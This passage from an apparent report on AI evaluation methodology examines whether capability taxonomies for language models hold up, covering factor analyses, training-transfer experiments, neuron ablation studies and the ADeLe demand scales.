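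Differences in difficulty can also make one ability look like two. Imagine equal numbers of weak, middling and strong models that differ in only one ability, and four tests of that ability:

| | Weak models | Middling models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on each of two easy tests | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Score on each of two hard tests | 10 | 10 | 80 |

The easy tests correlate perfectly with each other, and so do the hard tests, but an easy test and a hard test correlate at only 0.5. If the easy tests were about vocabulary and the hard ones about planning, the evaluator would probably report two domains. To avoid this, a battery should have easy and hard tests in each domain.

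### A factor analysis that includes size

The "structured capabilities model" that Kearns published in February 2026 is an attempt to handle size and measurement error together. It keeps the earlier measurement equation and adds a second one for the abilities:

x = Lf + e

f = w × log(n) + u

A model's scores, x, depend on its abilities, f, and on error, e. Its abilities depend on its number of parameters, n, and on whatever size doesn't predict, u. The numbers in w show how strongly size affects each ability. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out the relationship between size and abilities. Ruan and colleagues leave out e, so if a benchmark has confusing instructions, their ability estimates partly reflect how well models handle those instructions.

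Kearns also transforms the scores, because equal gains in ability don't produce equal gains in accuracy. A model can't score above 100%, and even one that guesses gets some multiple-choice questions right. If x is the score as a fraction and c is the chance of guessing correctly, the transformed score is, apart from constants for each task,

log[(x − c) / (1 − x)]

On a test with two options per question, the transformation converts 75% to 0, 90% to 1.39 and 98% to 3.18. The 8-point gain from 90% to 98% therefore becomes larger than the 15-point gain from 75% to 90%.

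The data come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hardy and colleagues also used. Kearns took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BBH, the leaderboard's collection of varied hard tasks. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Size alone explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores on a task, with the lowest share for working out who is lying and the highest for recognising a humorous change to a name.

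#### How well it fits

Kearns fitted four versions with five factors each. RMSEA is the measure of misfit used earlier, and lower is better.

| Version | RMSEA | Variance explained by the largest factors, as shares of the total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw scores, with size | 0.089 | Not given |
| Transformed scores, without size | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
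| Transformed scores, with size (the structured capabilities model) | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Adding size makes the fit slightly worse on this measure, because the model must then use only five abilities to account for size's correlations with all 19 scores as well. The AIC, for which lower is also better, improves when size is included. On the transformed scores it falls from 222,038 to 218,743, a large improvement for five extra parameters. This is good evidence that size helps predict scores.

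Kearns goes further and concludes that the dominant factor, which has a 72% share, is an illusory proxy for size. The table doesn't support this. Unlike the first version, the last one both includes size and uses transformed scores. The third version has no information about size, yet its largest factors have almost the same shares as those in the last, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor, rather than the inclusion of size.

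Other results in the thesis also suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Size explained 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Removing size from the scores lowered the strongest component's share of the total variance from roughly 62% to 49%, which is still a strong general component. Kearns allows the five factors to correlate, so some of what the tasks have in common may now appear as correlations between factors.

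#### How well it predicts

Kearns tested whether the abilities carry over to new tasks by leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out task to estimate how performance on it depends on those abilities, and predicted the top 20% from that relationship. The test is demanding because it requires predicting higher scores on the task than any used to estimate the relationship.

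The average squared error, in transformed units, was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model, 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.561 for size alone. Kearns reports that the difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The structured model was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if the two methods were equally accurate, it would still come out ahead on at least that many about 18% of the time. One task, about when a person could have gone somewhere, accounts for 70% of the difference in average error. Both methods did much better than size alone, so scores contain useful information about a model beyond its number of parameters.

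#### The three abilities

Kearns identifies three main abilities:

- The first affects tasks such as counting objects, reading a table and evaluating simple logical expressions. It starts to rise in fairly small models.
- The second affects logical deduction, judging causes and detecting sarcasm, and rises in larger models.
- The third affects tasks that require keeping track of several steps, such as following objects as people swap them. It is mostly present in the largest models.

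These groups make some sense, but they are also ordered from easy to hard, as in the table with one ability and two factors. The transformation only partly solves that problem, because when two models are both guessing, no transformation can show which is closer to solving the task. An easy tracking task would help tell these explanations apart. If scores on it group with the hard tracking tasks, the third factor probably reflects tracking, but if they group with counting, the factor probably reflects difficulty.

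### General factors without a general ability

Even if all the models were the same size and age, their scores could correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small processes, as in Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) recounts that Thomson realised as early as 1914 that correlations between people's test scores could be explained without a general factor.

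Suppose there are 100 processes, each varying independently from one model to another, and a test score is the sum of the processes that the test uses. Test A uses 64 of them, test B uses 49 and test C uses 36, all chosen at random. The correlation between two tests is the number of processes they share, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use:

| Tests | Processes they share, on average | Correlation |
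|---|---|---|
| A and B | 31.4 | 31.4 / √(64 × 49) = 0.56 |
| A and C | 23.0 | 23.0 / √(64 × 36) = 0.48 |
| B and C | 17.6 | 17.6 / √(49 × 36) = 0.42 |

A single general factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would give the same correlations. Each loading is the square root of the fraction of processes that the test uses, so a test with a high loading is just one that uses many processes. The tests also don't need a process that is common to all of them. If ten tests each use a random half of the 100 processes, every pair correlates at about 0.5, but there is only about a 9% chance that at least one process appears in all ten tests.

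*Measuring mental capacity*, a later paper on the same theory, calls the two explanations "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about how the brain works. Kovacs and Conway (2016) conclude in *Process Overlap Theory* that a general ability is sufficient to explain the correlations, but not necessary.

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's model is purely illustrative, that Thomson never claimed the mind works this way, and that the model effectively restates the general-factor theory from a different starting point. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who defends Thomson's argument, agrees that the model isn't "a serious depiction of how thought works" (quoted in the blog post *g, a statistical myth*). An illustration can show that correlations don't prove a general ability, but it isn't evidence that the processes in the model exist.

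Kovacs and Conway try to provide a more realistic account. In process overlap theory, a test item uses some processes that are specific to a domain, such as spatial ones, and some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind. Items in every domain use executive processes, though no single process is necessary for all items. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give the theory's formula. If every process counts equally, it becomes

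P = product over domains of 1 / (1 + e^(−M))

M is the sum of a person's margins (level minus demand) on the processes an item uses in one domain. Suppose an item needs two spatial processes, with margins of 2 and −1, and one executive process, with a margin of 0. The person has a 73% chance of meeting the spatial demands and a 50% chance of meeting the executive demand, so the chance of passing the whole item is 37%. A strong spatial process can make up for a weak spatial process, but no amount of spatial ability can raise the chance of passing above 50%. Weak executive processes therefore limit scores in every domain, which makes the scores correlate. Kovacs and Conway report that data simulated from this theory fit a model with a general factor, even though the simulation included no general ability.

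Kovacs and Conway's evidence comes from people. Brain damage can impair spatial abilities and spare verbal ones, or the reverse, which would be surprising if both relied on a single ability. Supporters of a general ability can reply that the damage affects only the specific abilities below it, though Kovacs and Conway think the neurological evidence makes this hard to defend. Language models may have no executive processes in this sense, but a model that often loses track of its instructions would fail items in every domain for a similar reason.

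If overlap between tests causes the correlations, purer tests should correlate less. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that, under sampling theory, the correlations would disappear if tests measured only the intended attribute, but that such tests appear impossible to develop. Haznitrama and colleagues' battery of tests, designed to isolate abilities, ranked models much as ordinary benchmarks did. That could mean that there is a general ability, or that the tests still overlap.

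### Factor structures change with the models

A general factor describes differences between the members of a group. Kovacs and Conway give the example of the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but no general factor, because there would be nobody to differ from. Human populations change slowly enough for psychologists to reuse their factor structures for decades, but AI developers replace most of the leading models within a year or so.

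Krakauer divided models into four periods and calculated the strongest component's share of the variance on four benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Strongest component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

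According to Krakauer, all the models' abilities rose together in the second period because every company was training larger models in much the same way. Companies then began to specialise, and in the last period some models learned to reason at length before answering, which helps more with difficult mathematics than with recalling facts.

The last period has only four models. With so few, the strongest component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated, so the observed 64% is close to chance. The 79% for the first period is no stronger as evidence, because with three models the chance figure is about 70%.

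The fall between the second and third periods is better supported. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to real differences in how companies built their models. But average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and correlations tend to fall when scores cluster near the top of a test. Krakauer found no statistically reliable second factor in either period.

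The general factor hasn't disappeared. In Zhu's data from July 2026, the strongest component still explained 79% of the variance in scores on 12 benchmarks, although this sample mixes models of different ages.

An evaluator who adds new models to an old sample can miss a change in how the tests group. When Krakauer did this, the strongest component's share on the four benchmarks never fell below 90%, because the gap between the oldest and newest models dominated the results. The evaluator should instead repeat the analysis on the new generation alone, with one entry per base model, and check whether the tests still group as the taxonomy predicts.

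This also applies to Kearns's three abilities. The leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025, when its creators judged that its benchmarks no longer captured progress in reasoning and acting as an agent. The three abilities describe the freely available models of that time, and current models' scores might not group the same way.

Rechecking is difficult because a single generation contains too few distinct models for a factor analysis, and covering a longer period to include more brings back the effect of release date. Evaluators can get more information from each model by using several tests per domain and analysing individual items, but the sample of models stays small. Until enough new models exist, they should publish the dates and base models behind a taxonomy's evidence and treat its domains as provisional for newer models.

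## Experiments that change one ability or one task demand

Correlations come from comparing different models, which also differ in size, age and training data. An experimenter can avoid these confounding differences by comparing a model with an altered copy of itself. If the copy gets extra training in mathematics and its history score doesn't change, size and age can't explain that result. An experiment can also separate two abilities that rise together in every model on the market.

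Neuropsychologists have long used this reasoning with patients. The people mentioned earlier who lose language after brain damage but can still do maths show a dissociation, in which something changes one ability and spares another. A double dissociation, in which other patients lose maths but keep language, is stronger evidence, because a one-way dissociation may only mean that one test is harder.

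Suppose a single ability determines success on two tests. The model's level is 3, the easy test demands 0 and the hard test demands 3, so the model scores 95% and 50% by the logistic rule used earlier for the word problem. Lowering the ability by one level reduces the easy score by 7 percentage points and the hard score by 23. The larger drop on the hard test could be mistaken for damage to a separate ability. But no change to the single ability could lower the easy score to 73% and leave the hard score at 50%.

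Even a double dissociation shows only that two tests depend on different things, which may not be the abilities the tests are named after. An arithmetic test and a history test could show a double dissociation because one uses digits and the other uses prose.

### Training on one domain and testing the others

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base solely on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which it made its own attempts and got a reward when the final answer was right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran much the same comparison on the same model and on Gemma-3-12B-IT. Each cell below gives the scores before training,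 after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, in that order.

| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60 / 85 / 88 | 76 / 88 / 87 | 81 / 80 / 83 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 30 / 22 / 41 | 29 / 19 / 35 | 31 / 9 / 31 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 11 / 69 / 65 | 54 / 62 / 66 | 69 / 50 / 65 |
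| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 43 / 56 / 58 | 42 / 56 / 47 | 38 / 33 / 36 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69 / 42 / 70 | 66 / 22 / 60 | 69 / 24 / 68 |

These experiments best support separating mathematics from instruction following. In the first study, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's mathematics score by 27 points and its instruction-following score by less than one point. Supervised tuning raised the mathematics score by almost as much but cut the instruction-following score by 27 points. This fits Hardy and colleagues' factor analysis, in which instruction following was one of the best candidates for separate reporting. But this is a one-way dissociation, because neither team trained a model only on following instructions to see whether its mathematics score stayed the same.

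These studies provide little evidence about whether planning is separate from mathematics. Huan and colleagues' model gained 55 points on a planning test after training on mathematics alone, which would be a serious problem for reporting the two as separate domains. However, most of that gain probably comes from how they tested the untrained model. Cheng and colleagues gave the same test to the same untrained model and got 54 instead of 11, and their trained model scored 66, almost the same as Huan and colleagues'. In Gemma, planning fell by four points.

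Gemma's results also show why a drop in another domain is hard to interpret. Supervised tuning barely changed its score on this mathematics test but cut its programming score from 31 to 9. With almost no gain in mathematics, a loss that large looks more like general damage from the training than evidence of how the two abilities are related.

#### Why the training method matters

Huan and colleagues conclude that gains from reinforcement learning spread to other domains, while supervised tuning often makes models forget what they had learned. If the training method alone determines whether a gain in mathematics carries over to programming, the presence or absence of transfer is poor evidence about the boundary between mathematical and programming ability.

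Later work suggests that part of the difference comes from the amount of data. In the set-up used by Hou, Zhang and colleagues in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning learns from eight attempts at each problem, while supervised tuning usually gives it one correct solution. When they matched the total at about 138,000 solutions, including wrong ones, the supervised model did about as well on general reasoning tests as the one trained by reinforcement learning. Training time also matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduces the weak transfer from mathematics after short supervised training but reports a different outcome after longer training. An evaluator who finds no transfer should therefore try more data and longer training before concluding that there is a boundary.

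#### Learning the answer format

Training can also raise scores in every domain by teaching a model how to present its answers. Hou and colleagues' untrained model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. One supervised model scored 1.1%, which is so far below chance that many of its answers were probably in a form the scoring program couldn't read. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, but it's impossible to tell from the scores how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

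*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that its base model scored 13% on a mathematics test, largely because it ignored the required answer template. Supervised tuning, which taught the template, raised the score to 55%. A useful control would be to train another copy of the base model on very easy questions in the same answer format. Any gain that this copy shares with the mathematics-trained copy isn't evidence that mathematical ability has spread.

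#### Four domains in every combination

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, come closer to a full test of dissociation because they trained on each of four domains and measured performance on all four. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems per domain. "Knights and knaves" are logic puzzles about people who each either always lie or always tell the truth, and the mixed puzzles cover 36 other kinds. The table shows gains in percentage points.

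| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Knights and knaves test | Mixed puzzles test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **+25.7** | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | **+27.3** | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +13.4 | **+76.6** | +3.4 |
| Mixed puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | **+26.7** |

Each test improved most after training on its own domain, as a taxonomy with these four headings would predict. But training on puzzles about liars raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training already included a lot of mathematics, and that practice on almost anything helps the model use it. Learning to give answers in the required format would have the same effect. Format is an even more likely explanation for some of the science gains, because the model started at 8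 to 11% on a test with four options per question, and mathematics training raised its score only to 20%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

The two puzzle columns show how easy it is to find a dissociation. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised scores on that test from 21% to 98% but barely changed scores on the mixed puzzles, while training on mixed puzzles improved mixed-puzzle scores twice as much as knights-and-knaves scores. By the logic of double dissociation these are two abilities, yet any published taxonomy would classify both as reasoning. The model probably got good at one kind of puzzle, since the training and test questions came from the same collection. To support a reasoning domain, training on one deduction test would have to improve scores on deduction tests that other people wrote, but not on tests outside the domain.

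The order of training also matters. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8% on science, slightly higher than the 38.3% from science training alone. Training on mathematics after science cut the science score to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. So the same data can help or harm another domain depending on what the model learned first, and a transfer result from one starting model may not hold for another.

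Training one ability can raise scores on tests of another even when the two are separate abilities. For example, mathematics training may improve physics scores because physics problems contain mathematics. This is a cross-loading, meaning that the physics scores depend on both abilities.

### Disabling parts of a model

Researchers can also damage part of a language model, roughly as a stroke damages part of a patient's brain. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, recorded the activity of a model's units (the individual numbers it computes at each layer) while it processed 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonsense words. They then set to zero the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences over nonsense. Models that normally continued "The quick brown fox" in the usual way then produced gibberish. Zeroing the same number of random units had little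 effect. The result held in all ten models they damaged.

This shows that some units matter much more for language than others, but it doesn't separate language from reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units can't process the question, so it fails any test posed in words. A person who has lost language can still take a test in digits or pictures.

They had less success with other domains. They looked for reasoning units by comparing activity on hard and easy arithmetic, and for theory-of-mind units by comparing activity on stories about people's false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Zeroing the reasoning units had the expected effect in only three of ten models, and zeroing the theory-of-mind units did so in only four of ten.

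*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same approach on 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with worse results. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the "mathematics" units did more damage on average than removing the "theory-of-mind" units. On a mathematics test, removing the least active units did more damage than removing the most active ones. Taken literally, this is evidence against a boundary between mathematics and theory of mind, but it is at least as strong evidence against the method, which assumes that the units most active during a task are the ones required for it.

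#### Neurons chosen by their effect on the answer

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons in a way that avoids this assumption. They wrote pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Each neuron then gets a score:

importance = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

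A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the difference and affects the answer. Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. While a model did one task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons for a different task and replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the alternative question. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

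| Domain | Loss when the neurons come from another task in this domain | Loss on other domains' tasks when the neurons come from this one | Loss in this domain when the neurons come from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language (mostly grammar) | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

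These are double dissociations with many tasks per domain, which the training studies lacked. They support separating grammar from reasoning, and formal from physical reasoning. The evidence for a separate social domain is weaker, because its losses were small and the difference wasn't statistically significant in either direction. Still, the pattern fits Burnell and colleagues, who put theory of mind under social cognition, better than Hendrycks and colleagues, who put it under reasoning. The results also count somewhat against Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view, quoted earlier, that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. That view may still be right about comprehension, since Han and colleagues' language tasks mostly test things like choosing between "is" and "are".

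Tasks in the same domain might share neurons because their prompts look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same opening question and two-example layout. When Han and colleagues controlled for prompt similarity, the link between sharing a domain and sharing neurons remained, but it was much weaker after controlling for the similarity of whole sentences (a coefficient of 0.14) than after controlling for cruder measures such as shared vocabulary (0.38 to 0.47). They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, an old model that fails the reasoning tasks, and the analysis didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is a good control because the prompts were identical, but GPT-2 tended to give the same answer to both questions in a pair, which leaves little for the method to trace.

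The separation is also a matter of degree. When Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one of the six models with the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the loss in other domains rose from about 2 points to 17, compared with 43 within the domain. A model seems to have many more unspecialised neurons than specialised ones.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes disabling theory-of-mind units in 20 models and concludes that theory of mind shares units with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means from context. Fang and colleagues list these as two domains, so an evaluator who uses their taxonomy should check whether models' scores on the two ever diverge.

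Han and colleagues found that mathematics and programming shared neurons, which supports grouping them. But *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compares the directions in which training on each of six domains would push a model's parameters, and finds that mathematics and programming are the most opposed pair. It suggests that the model was already so well trained in both that further practice only refined each separately. Yet when Cheng and colleagued added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 33% to 46%. Sharing neurons, pushing parameters the same way and improving each other's scores are apparently different properties, so a taxonomy could match one without matching the others.

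#### When internal structure doesn't matter

Burnell and colleagues define their faculties by what a system accomplishes, so evidence about neurons can't straightforwardly refute their taxonomy. If a model used one set of neurons to add digits and another to add numbers written as words, an evaluator could still reasonably report one arithmetic score. An evaluator could also reasonably report separate scores for two abilities that share all their neurons, if the model were much better at one.

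Evidence from inside a model matters more when an evaluator uses a domain score to predict how the model will change. If two domains rely on the same neurons, a developer who adjusts the model to fix one could easily damage the other. Training experiments test such predictions more directly because they measure the scores users will see after a change that developers actually make.

### Changing an irrelevant demand

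Evaluators can also change the items without changing the model. In the earlier word problem, if the weakest ability decides the result, adding a reading demand removes Model B's entire arithmetic advantage. That result would show that the "arithmetic" score was partly a reading score. The evaluator should also make the arithmetic harder to check that the test responds to what it is meant to measure. Without the reading demand, one more level of arithmetic difficulty would lower Model A's score from 27% to 12% and Model B's from 73% to 50%.

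The test is not a valid comparison of arithmetic when its other demands lower some models' scores more than others'. An equal drop for every model is less of a problem, because it leaves the comparison between models intact.

Han and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems both in digits and in words, which allows a comparison of this kind, although they had another purpose. When the problems involved multiplying or dividing three numbers, at least three of the six models reached the required 60% accuracy in digits, but only one did in words. The format seems to affect the score, even though arithmetic tasks in different formats relied on many of the same neurons. This evidence is only suggestive, because the example problems in the two formats use different numbers. A proper test would give each model the same problems in both formats. Haznitrama and colleagues provide stronger evidence, in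 this case for a boundary between vision and working memory. They found that a text description greatly improved GPT-5's score on an image-based memory test.

Some apparent effects of prompt wording come from the scoring. In a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, cited in *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), scores varied less across prompts once graders accepted any answer with the right meaning. This is another reason to examine the errors, as Bean and colleagues recommend.

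The change also has to be small enough not to alter the target demand. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' work, allows only typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. It treats a fully rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own checks. This is stricter than most evaluators would like, but rewording a logic problem can easily make it less difficult.

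Whether a task demand is irrelevant depends on how the evaluator has defined the domain. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes altering 545 written answers, by padding them with repeated text or introducing spelling errors, to see whether an automatic grader's scores would change. Lower scores for misspelled answers are a fault in a test of historical knowledge, but a test of writing ability should count spelling.

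## Whether a taxonomy predicts success on new tasks

If an evaluator reports that a model is good at arithmetic and poor at reading, the model should do well on new questions that need a lot of arithmetic and little reading, and badly on questions that need the reverse. Evaluators can compare taxonomies by testing such predictions. If raters describe the same questions using two taxonomies, the one that captures more of what makes questions hard should better predict which ones the model gets right.

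Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They used ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), the scales that the Cambridge study of workplace capabilities later adapted. They rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, gave the items to 15 language models, and tried to predict which items each model would get right. They then repeated the predictions with simpler versions of their scales and with rival taxonomies.

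### How ADeLe rates an item

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (11) | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction and learning, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities |
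| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the item, or one like it, has appeared elsewhere), volume (how long a competent person would need) |

A nineteenth number, "unguessability", is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing. It is 75% for a question with four options.

Zhou and colleagues treat two capabilities as distinct if many tasks could require a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two always go together in existing models. Because this criterion depends on what tasks could require, no pattern of model scores could refute it. Predicting success on new tasks is therefore a more serious test of the scales than the argument for choosing them.

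Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, and the levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) can meet the demand, so level 2 is one person in ten and level 4 is one in a thousand. The rubrics don't always follow this rule. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally-Anne problem might be level 4 for modelling other minds. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds get this right. If the problem is level 4, then a level-4 demand on modelling other minds is much easier for people than a level-4 demand on chemistry, and an ability of 4 isn't equally impressive on the two scales.

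GPT-4o rated the items on one scale at a time, using a written description of each level and three example items per level. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 items and removed 16% because GPT-4o gave them the lowest mark for clarity, objectivity or the accuracy of the answer key. They later removed about 12% of the remainder because two grading models didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Removing these items was sensible, but people also ask AI systems ambiguous questions, and success on those is probably harder to predict.

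### How well people and GPT-4o agree

Five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. They then discussed the items on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. Agreement is measured with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for ratings spread as widely as random ones. Before the discussion, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings was 0.86, with a range of 0.75 to 0.94.

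On a six-level scale, 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.9 of a level. That is enough to separate easy items from hard ones, but not to reliably separate level 3 from level 4. Some of the disagreement comes from GPT-4o's inconsistency. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, the agreement between its new and earlier ratings was 0.92.

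Some errors are larger. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation 4 for knowledge of applied sciences. The human raters gave it 0, presumably because they regarded it as natural science. High average agreement can hide mistakes like this one, where GPT-4o assigns a question to the wrong domain.

The raters had developed the scales themselves, so an evaluator would need outside raters to test whether other people can apply them.

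### What the benchmarks demand

Once every item has a rating on every scale, an evaluator can check whether a benchmark requires what its creators say it measures. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark "sensitive" to an ability if its items' demands for that ability average at least 2 and have a standard deviation of at least 1, and "specific" if its average demand for everything else is below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions for everything it claimed to measure.

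| Benchmark | What its creators say it measures | What it is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| LSAT (law school admission) | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading comprehension | Everyday and social-science knowledge |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation, extracting patient details, arithmetic | Attention and scanning |
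| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning, abstraction, identifying relevant information, attention and scanning |

The table makes some of these benchmarks look worse than they are. If every LSAT question required logical reasoning at level 3, the standard deviation would be 0 and the test would count as insensitive to logical reasoning, even though it would separate models with an ability of 2 from models with an ability of 4. The verdict also depends on how Zhou and colleagues translate the creators' claims about what a benchmark measures. MedCalcBench's creators say it measures extracting patient details, among other things, and finding details in a long medical note sounds a lot like attention and scanning. But Zhou and colleagues translated the claims into quantitative reasoning and two kinds of knowledge, so attention counts as an unintended demand.

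The profiles are more convincing as explanations of conflicting results. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to reason at length, got 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH, 59.1% on the science benchmark GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. People have used all four to test reasoning, so one could quote these scores to argue that the model can reason or that it can't. Its estimated abilities in quantitative and logical reasoning are 4.5 and 4.3. A typical GSM8K item demands 2 and 1, while many items in the hard half of OlymMATH demand 4 or 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy half of OlymMATH, but the model does slightly worse on it because it also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

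*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, found that accuracy collapsed as the number of discs grew, and concluded that the models weren't really reasoning. By ADeLe's ratings, the larger puzzles mostly increase volume, while the reasoning demand stays at around 2 to 4. This distinction is useful because a person who can solve the puzzle with three discs might still slip up somewhere in a thousand moves. But it depends on how reasoning is defined, and someone who thinks it includes keeping a long argument free of errors could call the same result a failure of reasoning.

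### Reading an ability off a success curve

To estimate one model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues:

1. take the items at each level of the scale, leaving out any item that has a higher rating on another scale
2. calculate the share of items that the model gets right at each level
3. fit a falling logistic curve to these shares
4. take the area under the curve as the ability.

If the curve starts near 100%, the area is about equal to the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural sciences, the area is 4.3. The model got 62% of the 3,785 items in that analysis right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower that percentage to below 40%, but it wouldn't change the success rate at each level, so the ability would stay the same.

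The area is a less meaningful measure of ability for a weak model with a flat curve. If the chance of success at level x is 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − m))), where m is the level at which the model succeeds half the time and k is the steepness, then the area from 0 upwards is ln(1 + e^(km)) / k. With m = 4 and k = 1, the area is 4.02, which is close to m, as intended. With m = 1 and k = 0.5, it is 1.95, almost one level above m. Abilities above 5 are extrapolations, since the scale has no higher levels. They also depend on an invented data point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half the weight in fitting the curve.

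Zhou and colleagues emphasise that this method uses only one model's answers, whereas the loadings in a factor analysis can change whenever someone adds new models. This is an advantage because the models change every few months. But the estimated abilities still depend on which items are in the battery. An item that demands level 4 in both logical reasoning and mathematical knowledge counts toward both curves. Going by the item counts on the published curves, the average item contributes to about three of the 18 abilities. Some of the estimated abilities will rise and fall together because they share items, as Hudson's work activities do.

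#### Model size and reasoning at length

The 15 models are five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, four small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, and six OpenAI models, from the primitive Babbage-002 to o1. Knowledge mostly increased with model size. The models trained to write out a long chain of thought were better at quantitative and logical reasoning, at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds, even with only 7 billion parameters. In both the Llama and Qwen families, abilities rose very little from the second-largest model to the largest.

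If size raises knowledge and reasoning training raises reasoning, that is some evidence that the two abilities are separate. This evidence is weaker than that from the training experiments, because these models differ in many other ways. The reasoning models could also write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while the others were limited to 2,000. The result for modelling other minds is the least reliable, because it comes from only about 340 items.

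### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks

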